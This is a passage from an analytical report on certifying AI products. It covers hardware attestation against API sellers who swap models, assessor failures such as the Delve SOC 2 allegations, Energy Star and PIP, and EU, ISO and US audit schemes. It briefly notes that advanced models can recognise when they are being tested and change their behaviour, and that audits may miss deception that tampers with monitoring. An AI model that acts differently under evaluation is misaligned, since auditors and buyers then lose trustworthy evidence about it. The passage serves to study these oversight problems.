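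An assessor could avoid much of this conflict by requiring sellers to declare their system prompt and settings, then running the reference copy with the same ones. Any remaining difference would be more suspicious. The certificate would apply to the model with that prompt and those settings, which describes what the customer uses more closely than the model's name alone.

### Attestation by the hardware

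In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably for every service against a determined seller, and in the later conference version they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". They trained programs to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed version, but the programs were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a seller can use the system prompt to make it give a false one. The most sensitive software method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, but many services do not reveal these, and the same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware.

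That verdict now looks too harsh for the simplest fraud, because the 2026 tests reliably catch a seller who answers every request with a clearly different model. The verdict still holds when the seller lightly compresses the advertised model, substitutes certain close relatives of it, or recognises the test.

Cai and colleagues favour attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the program or model it is running. A scheme that connected a certificate to the model in use could work in four steps:

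1. The assessor publishes a hash of the certified model's files and of the software that runs it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code.
2. The seller loads the model into a protected area of a chip, where even the machine's owner cannot alter it. The chip calculates the hash of what the seller has loaded and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer.
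3. The buyer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. It also sends a random number for the chip to include in the statement, so that the seller cannot reuse an old one.
4. The buyer's software encrypts its requests so that only the protected area can read them. Otherwise the seller could show a valid statement from one machine and send the questions to another.

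A seller cannot produce this signature for a different model without breaking the hardware's security. The seller also cannot avoid detection by using a substitute for only some requests, because every request has to go to the protected area. Legitimate changes to the settings cause no false alarms as long as the published hash also covers the settings.

The slowdown from protection seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without protection. When the chip handled 64 requests at once, protection reduced its total output by less than 3%, but the first word took about 16% longer to arrive. The slowdown may differ for large models that run on many chips.

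The main obstacle is that sellers have to take part, by using suitable chips and offering the signed statements. Someone also has to publish the hashes. A shadow API that resells a closed model does not have the model's files, so the developer would have to supply the attestation. A seller that is substituting models has a strong incentive to refuse, and buyers could treat a refusal as a warning only once attestation was common among honest sellers. Buyers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller.

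Attestation identifies the model but provides no evidence that it is safe. The assessor may have tested it badly or never asked the questions that matter to a particular buyer. An update changes the hash, so the old certificate no longer matches, but the mismatch doesn't show whether the new version is better or worse. A toy maker, for example, could give a shop a valid signature for every answer its toy gives, proving that each came from a certified model. If that model sometimes gives dangerous answers, the toy will give them to children too.

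## Reported failures of assessors

A certificate is no more reliable than the examination behind it, and buyers almost never see that examination. Most evidence of bad examinations comes from leaks, undercover tests and injured customers.

The most recent leak concerns Delve, a US start-up that helps other companies prepare for security audits. In March 2026 an anonymous former customer accused it of supplying audit reports with no real audit behind them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve denies this. Its customers included LiteLLM, whose software connects other companies' programs to AI models. The audits covered data security and did not test how any AI model behaves.

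### What a SOC 2 report is

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an auditor's opinion on how well a company protects the data it holds, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The audit does not result in a certificate, but sellers present it as if it did. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's website described the company as SOC 2 "certified".

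The company being audited describes its systems and lists its security measures, known as controls, such as deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves. The auditor designs a test for each control, examines the evidence and records the result. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, which was three months for Delve's customers. Only a firm of certified public accountants licensed by a US state board may sign the report, and a report from an unlicensed firm has no legal standing, as the website SOC 2 Auditors explains.

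The audited company pays for its own SOC 2 audit, just as toy makers pay kidSAFE. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but a start-up that wants to sell software to large firms practically needs one because their purchasing departments ask for it. Clarence Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, calls the report the "de facto signal of trust" between businesses.

Start-ups resent the cost of audits. Insight Partners, which led Delve's $32 million funding round in 2025, complains in *Scaling AI-native compliance* that audits take several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Delve promised results in days. It first quoted DeepDelver's employer $15,000, but the company eventually paid $6,000, which also covered a certificate for ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a test in which hired experts try to break into the company's systems.

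### The leaked drafts

In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was public. DeepDelver and employees of other customers compared the leaked files, which included 494 SOC 2 reports, almost all of them drafts for different companies. They found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of the reports. The other report had its own description of the company but the same tests and conclusions as the rest.

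A shared template could explain identical descriptions more easily than identical test results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports contained statements that the company had had no security incident, no significant change in key staff and no departing customer, so the auditor could not test the related controls. If 95% of such companies go three months without a significant change in key staff, the chance that 259 independent companies all did so is about one in 600,000.

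Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had described its business. One apparent test file gave the company's name as "g" and included an auditor's report. If the file is authentic, the text of the opinion was written before there was anything to assess, though nobody issued that report to a customer.

DeepDelver also alleges that over 99% of Delve's recent customers went through two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, which had US addresses but operated from India. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy blog Development Corporate. An auditor's price is better evidence of its quality than its location is. When DeepDelver contacted Gradient, the firm offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for less than $2,000 together, which at $100 an hour would pay for less than 20 hours of work on both audits. The polluting plants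 in Gujarat also paid their auditors less than a proper audit cost.

### What Delve admits and what it denies

The table compares the main allegations with Delve's statements in its *Response to Misleading Claims* and in an email to customers that DeepDelver quotes.

| Statement | Delve's position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could open a spreadsheet with links to customers' draft reports | Confirms this and blames human error | Admitted |
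| Customers received a draft before the auditors tested their controls | Describes its process in this order | Admitted |
| The drafts already contained the auditors' results | Gives no direct answer, but calls overlap between reports normal | Alleged |
| Auditors signed the drafts without testing anything | Replies that licensed auditors test independently and issue the final reports | Alleged and denied |
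| Delve supplied false evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | Replies that the minutes are templates, which customers must correct | Text admitted, falsity denied |

Delve's best argument is that companies audited against the same standard will have similar reports. This is true of the list of controls, but it does not explain why hundreds of companies would have the same results, or how anyone could have known the results before the tests.

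The dispute is therefore about whether auditors changed the drafts before signing. DeepDelver compared several final reports with the leaked drafts, including one for a company called Ziina, and found nothing new except a digital signature. Either the auditors tested these companies and their findings matched the template exactly, or they did not test them. The auditors' test records could settle the question, but neither side has published any.

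DeepDelver is an unhappy customer, not a neutral witness, and admits adopting security policies that the company knew were inaccurate. But the case against Delve rests mainly on the files, which other people can check.

In April, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". It had removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and it was offering customers free repeat audits. Kaushik did not admit fraud. He wrote that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign. That may be true, but the theft would not show whether the data was accurate.

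### What others did next

Most of the established facts concern how others reacted to the fraud accusations against Delve. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar called this "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named Wispr Flow, 11x and Lovable as customers that were moving to competitors, but Lovable said it was not a Delve customer, according to Infinity Compliance.

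LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would repeat its certification through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors. It has since finished the SOC 2 part, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM's software that spring, which led to a data breach at the AI training company Mercor. At least one person suing Mercor has also sued Delve and the company behind LiteLLM, according to an article carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The plaintiff may struggle to show that Delve's conduct caused the breach, since an honest SOC 2 audit might not have prevented it either. IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that if Delve's reports were flawed, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on them.

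The AICPA responded by tightening peer review, in which one accounting firm checks another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) does not mention Delve but describes the same problem. If a firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients, its audits do not meet professional standards. This contradicts Delve's defence regarding tests. Delve may not have been the only cause of the new guidance, because the journal published a warning about "fast and easy" SOC reports in February, before DeepDelver's article.

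Reviewers who suspect a problem are now supposed to compare several SOC 2 audits, often about five. This should catch a firm that copies every report, since any two would expose it. If a firm copies half its reports, a random five will include at least two copied ones 81% of the time. If it copies a fifth of them, the chance falls to 26%. Reviews are also infrequent. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, says they usually happen about every three years, while in Delve's case hundreds of drafts were produced in a few months.

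Peer review also covers only the accountants. Delve is a software company, so it needs no licence that a state board could withdraw. The central allegation, that the audits were not genuine, remains unproven, and news coverage from the spring of 2026 mentions no finding on it by a court, regulator or licensing board.

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use little energy. In 2009 and 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the programme by inventing four companies and applying for the label for 20 products that did not exist.

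Fifteen of the 20 products were certified, two were rejected and three received no response. The certified products included an alarm clock powered by petrol and an "air cleaner" whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster attached.

Energy Star relied on energy figures from manufacturers and did not verify them. Only four of the 20 applications required any independent check. The programme rejected two applications, both in cases where it required verification by an outside firm it had chosen. In a third case, the investigators got past the requirement by declaring that their product met a safety standard. Two rejections are few, but they fit the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors became more truthful after plants could no longer choose them.

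Real companies found two of the invented firms on Energy Star's list of partners and asked to buy their products. These buyers had consulted an official source, as careful buyers are supposed to, but a public register doesn't protect buyers from an assessor that adds bad products to it.

Within weeks of the GAO's report, the government ended automatic approvals and began requiring laboratory results. From 2011, manufacturers needed tests from a recognised laboratory and certification by an outside body. The certifying bodies also had to retest a sample of certified products every year.

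### PIP and its notified body

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. Its notified body, the German assessor TÜV Rheinland, reviewed the design documents and certified PIP's quality system, the procedures that were supposed to make every implant match the approved design.

PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. The assessor did not test any implants or examine PIP's business records during those years. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

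A French criminal court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. Courts disagreed about whether the assessor, TÜV Rheinland, was also responsible. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to investigate if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected one patient's claim. In France, the highest court overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the assessor negligent in 2021.

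An injured buyer therefore could not count on compensation from the assessor, even after a proven fraud and years of litigation. The EU has since required notified bodies that assess such devices to make surprise visits to manufacturers.

### Which failures a buyer could have noticed

The three cases involve different failures, and a check that exposes one may miss the others.

| Failure | Closest case | What would expose it |
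|---|---|---|
| The assessor examines nothing | Delve's auditors, if the allegations are true | Comparing reports on different companies, or asking for the evidence behind one |
| The assessor examines papers but not products | Energy Star | Testing the product, or applying with an invented one |
| The maker deceives an honest assessor | PIP | Surprise visits, tests of products already sold, or a comparison of purchases with output |

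The three cases overlap, since nobody seems to have looked closely at the alarm clock's papers either, and TÜV Rheinland might have caught PIP if it had tested the implants. In each, the seller went through an assessor, unlike the toy sellers who printed a CE mark on goods that nobody had assessed.

Large buyers could have noticed the failure alleged at Delve. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a small customer may see only one, but a bank with hundreds of suppliers could search their reports for identical sentences. It could also look up the auditor's latest peer review, although SOC 2 Auditors warns that many buyers check only that the firm is enrolled in peer review and never read the result.

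DeepDelver writes that many large firms accepted the report without reading it, but some stricter buyers became suspicious and asked for the results of the break-in test, which had never taken place. DeepDelver's employer lost several deals while it tried to answer such questions. Asking for one underlying document was enough to expose the problem, but this works only for a buyer whose business the seller badly wants. A parent who asks a toy maker for its test records, for example, will probably get no answer.

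When an assessor reads only documents, buyers can sometimes check the product themselves. A household can measure a fridge's electricity use with a cheap power meter, but it can't test an AI toy for rare dangerous answers. If an AI certificate is based only on the developer's documents, buyers therefore have to take the developer's word. An undercover application like the GAO's, made with a deliberately faulty chatbot, would reveal whether an assessor relies only on documents.

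Patients could not have detected PIP's fraud, nor could an assessor that looked only at what PIP chose to show it. The fraud was harder to hide in the company's accounts. For example, if each implant holds 300 grams of gel, a factory that sells 50,000 implants a year needs 15 tonnes. Invoices for only three tonnes of the approved gel would mean that the other 12 tonnes came from somewhere else.

The same calculation would work for an AI toy that is supposed to use a certified model. If 10,000 toys each have 1,000 conversations a year, the model's developer should have billed the toy maker for ten million conversations. A much smaller bill would suggest that another model handled the rest. This check doesn't require access to the model or depend on the chip, but the assessor has to get the bill from the developer, since a dishonest toy maker could forge its own copy.

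### From single cases to a failure rate

These cases show that assessors can certify products that do not exist and miss a fraud for years, but they do not show how often this happens. If one assessor in 100 is exposed, it may be that only one failed, or that 20 failed and only 5% of those failures came to light. An increase in reported failures could mean that more assessors failed or that more failures were exposed.

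Even the leaked drafts come from a single company's files. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, but many other companies also sell help with SOC 2. Oliver, an accountant commenting on the affair, argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that buyers and sellers have turned the whole audit into "a checkbox exercise", but the leak is not enough to establish whether he is right about the rest of the industry.

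In the Energy Star test, 15 of the 20 products that investigators had designed to be bad were certified. That is the success rate among applicants, whereas the forgery rate, the share of all makers of bad products who get certified, also depends on how many of them apply. If one in ten had applied and three quarters of those had succeeded, the forgery rate would have been 7.5%.

A defender of certification could argue that these cases show the system correcting itself. Energy Star introduced laboratory tests, the EU required surprise visits, and Delve lost customers within weeks. According to the theory of assessors' reputations, assessors stay honest because they fear such losses. Delve's case supports this argument, especially because customers left so quickly, before anyone had proved the allegations.

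But assessors are penalized only after a failure is exposed, and in each case outsiders exposed it. A customer compared leaked files, congressional investigators submitted fictitious products, and a national regulator searched a factory. PIP kept its certificate for more than 12 years. The assessor can also escape the penalty. Delve's customers can leave Delve, but an audit firm can offer the same service through another intermediary. A seller refused by one assessor can also look for a more lenient one.

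PIP's fraud was eventually discovered because surgeons noticed its implants rupturing. Hidden safety faults in an AI toy may never produce a noticeable pattern of failures, so a careless assessor could keep all its clients for years.

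## What AI certification schemes require, read against the evidence

A scheme's rules partly determine how long a careless assessor can keep its clients. Two schemes for AI already exist. The EU's 2024 AI Act will require a conformity assessment for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lets organisations get a certificate for how they manage AI. Two proposals would go further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) calls for certificates based on how a product affects people once they use it.

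| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | Law, but the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027 | Sellers of high-risk AI systems in the EU |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary and in use | Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI |
| Frontier AI auditing | Proposal of January 2026 | Developers whose models are at most a year behind the best |
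| Outcome certification | Proposal of July 2026 | AI systems in high-stakes settings |

Both proposals come partly from people who would benefit if certification spread. The Digital Trust Council published the outcome proposal, and one of the paper's authors is affiliated with the council. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate, test or insure AI, such as METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company.

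The evidence from other markets suggests five questions to ask of each scheme: what the assessor examines, who chooses and pays the assessor, how a buyer can check the certificate, what happens when the model changes, and whether anyone can penalise a small seller abroad.

### What the assessor examines

High-risk systems under the AI Act include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring, and some AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. These systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who checks compliance, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the rules for products.

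| High-risk system | When the seller may assess itself |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | If it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise it needs a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | Always |
| AI in products with their own EU rules | If the product's rules allow it and the seller has applied standards or specifications that also cover all the AI requirements |

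For most listed uses, then, the CE mark will be a self-declaration. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the seller's steps. A company selling software to screen job applicants, for example, checks that its quality management meets the Act's rules, compares its own technical file with the requirements, and checks its design process. It then signs a declaration and adds the mark.

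De Almeida and colleagues found that a label raises trust in hiring software, but the finding may not apply to this mark because their largest study described a review by outside experts. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses if self-assessment works badly and there are enough notified bodies to do it.

The 2026 amendments also make it harder to tell whether an AI toy is high-risk. An AI component that only assists users or adds convenience does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amended text doesn't settle whether a toy's chatbot counts. A toy maker could argue that the chatbot is there to entertain, and a regulator could reply that a chatbot which tells a child where to find knives is dangerous.

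An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. The assessor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, has made named people responsible for it, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews its own work. A toy maker could pass by showing that it follows a procedure for testing conversations, even if the procedure is too weak to find rare dangerous answers. The organisation also decides which of its activities the certificate covers, so a certificate for the office that trains a model may not apply to the team that builds the toy.

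TÜV Rheinland had also certified a management system at PIP, the maker of the fraudulent breast implants, though it reviewed the implants' design as well. The international rules for management certificates forbid companies from putting the assessor's mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers could think someone had tested the product. A seller can still mention the certificate on its website, where a buyer may make the same mistake.

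Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computer security and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much it could have missed.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of tests, and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
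| 2 | Months of gathering direct evidence from a sample of systems and processes | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years of access to information on all company activities | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Hardware proofs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

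They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible in 2027 with large investments.

The two levels available now would probably not catch a company like PIP, whose staff hid the evidence before each visit. Even level 2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. But they could catch carelessness, or a company that publishes only its best test results. Level 2 auditors must also check that the company has deployed the same model they tested, which a management certificate or a review of the technical file would not establish.

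Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that most evaluations stop at a model's outputs, such as its test scores or how often it refuses harmful requests. They want evidence of real effects on people, including benefits as well as the absence of harm. Such evidence would address the kind of gap Edelman found between TRUSTe's privacy rules and what visitors to certified sites cared about.

But measuring outcomes requires large, expensive studies. Suppose an AI tutor raises the share of pupils who pass an exam from 70% to 75%. A study would need about 1,250 pupils with the tutor and 1,250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting rare harms would require far larger groups. A new product has no outcomes to measure, so an honest newcomer would have to sell without the certificate at first. Antonissen and colleagues found no published evidence on outcomes even for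 CE-marked lung screening software.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Audits of polluting plants in Gujarat became far more truthful after the plants stopped choosing and directly paying their auditors. The AI Act mostly keeps the older arrangement, in which the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. According to the European Commission's text, the seller of a biometric system that needs assessment by a notified body may choose any such body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority assesses it instead.

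Under another exception, added by the 2026 amendments, the Commission is responsible for the outside assessment of a high-risk system if the company built it on its own general-purpose model or if it is part of a very large online platform. The Commission delegates the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The company pays the notified body directly.

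This procedure removes the company's choice of assessor, as in Gujarat, but the company still pays the assessor and the procedure adds no independent repeat measurements, so the improvement may be smaller than it was there. Few systems will go through it, mainly biometric ones, because it excludes most AI in regulated products and most other listed uses need no outside assessor.

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its assessor. It can choose an unaccredited assessor, since nothing stops a consultancy from issuing its own certificate. An accredited assessor at least has to satisfy an accreditation body that it is competent and independent.

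The auditing proposal has the most detailed rules on independence. Payment must not depend on the audit's result, lead auditors may not own shares in the company they audit, and staff who move between auditors and developers should observe a waiting period. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor may be lenient to win future work even if its fee is fixed, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

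They also want auditors not to depend heavily on one client. Other industries commonly limit a single client to 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least ten to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. There may not be that many frontier developers, let alone enough to support several competing auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work. Strausz's model implies that an auditor with few clients has little future income to lose by being dishonest with one. A large client's threat to leave is also more serious for such an auditor.

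Independent verification is also central to outcome certification. In the existing schemes that Papakonstantinou and colleagues take as examples, the certified company usually pays for verification. If it did so for outcome certification, the conflict of interest could be worse than for a laboratory test. Deciding whether a product did more good than harm involves many judgments, such as which benefits to count and how long to follow users, and a lenient assessor can make each of them in its client's favour.

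### How a buyer can check

A CE mark on AI software can be a digital image, which anyone can copy. If a notified body assessed the system, the body's identification number must follow the mark. Hiring software has no such number if the seller did the assessment, so a buyer who knows the rule can at least tell a self-declaration from an outside assessment.

The EU is also setting up a public database. Sellers must register a high-risk system there before putting it on the market, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although the public cannot see some entries related to security. This is better than the situation for ordinary toys, which have no general public register. But sellers only have to register AI for the listed uses, not AI in toys or medical devices, and they supply the information themselves. Energy Star's partner list included fictitious companies,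 and an entry in the EU database likewise does not prove that a product is good.

Sellers who decide that their system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the list of high-risk uses, also have to register it. The 2026 amendments removed the summary of the seller's reasons from the register entry, so buyers can no longer read that summary, though authorities can ask for the full assessment.

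A business buyer can also check whether a notified body is competent. The amendments introduced codes for the kinds of AI each body may assess, with separate codes for systems that process images, generate content or act as agents. A body authorised to assess image software could therefore not assess chatbots on that authorisation alone. Notified bodies for medical devices and other products may temporarily assess high-risk AI without a separate AI authorisation if an authority has already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028.

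A buyer shown an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check its scope and accreditation as well as the name. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary of each audit that states its level, its exclusions and any information the company refused to provide. An oversight body could also run a public website with each developer's latest results. An investor or insurer could use this information, but a parent often cannot tell which model a toy uses.

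Papakonstantinou and colleagues set the demanding goal of letting buyers compare certified products and inspect the evidence. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people used a simple badge fairly well to choose between AI systems but badly misjudged when to use AI at all. A fuller report on outcomes might help professional buyers more than the public.

### What happens when the model changes

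The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. A developer that updates its model every three months would release 16 versions in four years. The seller needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are exempt if the seller described them in advance. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it finds that the system no longer complies.

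The long delay before the rules apply also gives companies time to release products that may never have to comply. The European Union moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market on those dates does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. For example, a company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies without a conformity assessment. If the system is intended for public authorities, the seller has until August 2030 to comply.

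For some years, therefore, buyers will be unable to tell whether a product without a CE mark is being sold illegally or is just old enough to be exempt. The exemption also gives careful sellers a reason to delay major safety improvements, because such a change would bring the whole system under the rules. Frequent updates will probably end most exemptions before long, unless sellers persuade authorities that each change was too small to count.

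ISO/IEC 42001 certificates normally last three years, with a shorter review every year. A new model does not invalidate the certificate, because the certificate covers the organization's system for managing AI rather than any particular model.

Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose certificates that name the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and that lapse automatically when any of these changes materially. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, examine each major release when it happens, and use software to monitor the running service. This would catch a company that switched to a cheaper model the week after a review.

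There is still no consensus on what counts as a material change, according to Brundage and colleagues. If every small update cancelled a certificate, buyers would soon learn to ignore cancellations, but if only new models did, a developer could weaken a safety filter and keep its certificate. For products with a published configuration, hardware attestation could at least show that something had changed.

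This problem is hardest for outcome certificates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want continuing evidence because models, users and uses all change. But if a study takes a year and the developer replaces the model every three months, the results combine data from several models, most of which are no longer on sale.

### Whether anyone can penalise a small seller abroad

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the law firm Cooley. Sellers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it if their systems are high-risk. The toy inspections give little reason to rely on this requirement, because some representatives' addresses were missing or appeared to be private homes.

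Even a seller that authorities can reach may have little to fear from a fine. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 amendments extended the lower cap to somewhat larger firms. A company with annual sales of €100,000 can therefore be fined at most €3,000.

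The seller in the earlier example gained 80,000 from a false mark on sales of about that size. If forging the mark cost 500, a fine of 3,000 would not deter the seller even if detection were certain. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which is a heavier penalty for a company with an established product but not for one that can return under a new name. The lower cap on fines protects small firms from ruin, whether they made an honest mistake or cheated on purpose.

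The only penalty an ISO assessor can impose is withdrawing its certificate, and the organisation may then find another assessor. A body that certified outcomes would also have to rely mainly on withdrawal, unless a law or a large buyer required its certificate. The frontier audits would cover companies that are easy to identify, but not the toy vendors and resellers that disappear.

### The US dispute over licensing evaluators

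All these schemes depend on competent assessors, and people in the United States disagree about who should be allowed to be one. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of advanced models to use outside evaluators and would set standards and licensing requirements for them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) explains in the opinion piece *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft also requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves.

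Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of certain disasters within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the same thresholds. The government would also have to persuade a court, which would not defer to the evaluators.

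Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Car emissions inspectors have competed in a similar way, winning customers with easy passes. Nat Purser of AVERI, where Brundage works, objects that the rules could not keep up with the technology. The draft would override many state laws on frontier AI but would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten those standards.

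Anthropic told Politico that the bill reflected proposals it had promoted since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Hashim strongly criticises the draft, but thinks its rules on company security, models that escape their developers' control and AI that does AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. He also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about how the government might use rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them on everyone.

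Mowshowitz's criticism also points to a real argument against licensing. A government that can withdraw an evaluator's licence can pressure the evaluator, and through it a developer that officials dislike. Licensing could also keep out new evaluators when experts are scarce. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the scarcity but still want accreditation, with an independent body that inspects auditors and can remove bad ones. Such a body would be less exposed to political pressure than a government department, although under their proposal the government would approve its standards.

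Evidence from Gujarat suggests that a licence is not enough to keep auditors honest. Auditors there already had licences to lose, yet they became far more truthful only when the rules on assignment, payment and repeat checks changed. A licence does give a regulator something to revoke when an auditor fails those checks. Without one, a dishonest evaluator that loses its reputation could register again under another name.

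Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws. According to Hashim, Anthropic's head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

### Whether careful developers would earn a premium

Supporters of certification mainly argue that it would let careful developers charge more. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply Akerlof's lemons argument to AI firms that pay for safety teams and testing. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital investors, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Only 27% felt they had the expertise in-house, and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some investors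 would use a reliable certificate.

They think publishing more information would not solve the problem, because a firm that describes its product's weaknesses helps competitors and people who want to sue it. Brundage and colleagues add that many details about security have to stay secret. An assessor can look at confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion, which is an advantage over disclosure if buyers have reason to trust the assessor.

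Laser labels on watermelons and eBay's seller badge suggest that buyers may pay more when a mark signals quality, but those buyers could soon judge the melon or the delivery for themselves. For AI safety, the only evidence is what people say about labels.

Supporters of certification raise some of the best objections to it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models can increasingly tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The earlier frauds required a dishonest seller, but this problem could produce a misleading result even when an honest developer submits the right model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors keep their questions secret, stop developers from training on them, and add marked data that could later reveal whether a model had been trained on the test. These measures make it harder to prepare a model for the test, but they do not stop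 it from recognising that it is being tested.

Certificates also cost small firms more in proportion to their sales. A $300,000 audit is trivial for a developer with billions in revenue. For a company that sells 10,000 toys a year, it comes to $30 per toy, which is all the profit a good seller made on each toy in the earlier toy market. A company that sold a million toys would pay 30 cents per toy. Brundage and colleagues designed these audits for frontier developers, but any thorough test has a large fixed cost. Finding a rare dangerous answer takes as many conversations for a small product as for a popular one.

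To reduce this burden, the EU lets small and somewhat larger firms submit the technical file on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, may also simplify parts of their quality management if they have no partner or linked companies. These measures help if they remove paperwork that provides little evidence of safety, but not if they remove useful evidence and so make the mark easier for bad sellers to get.

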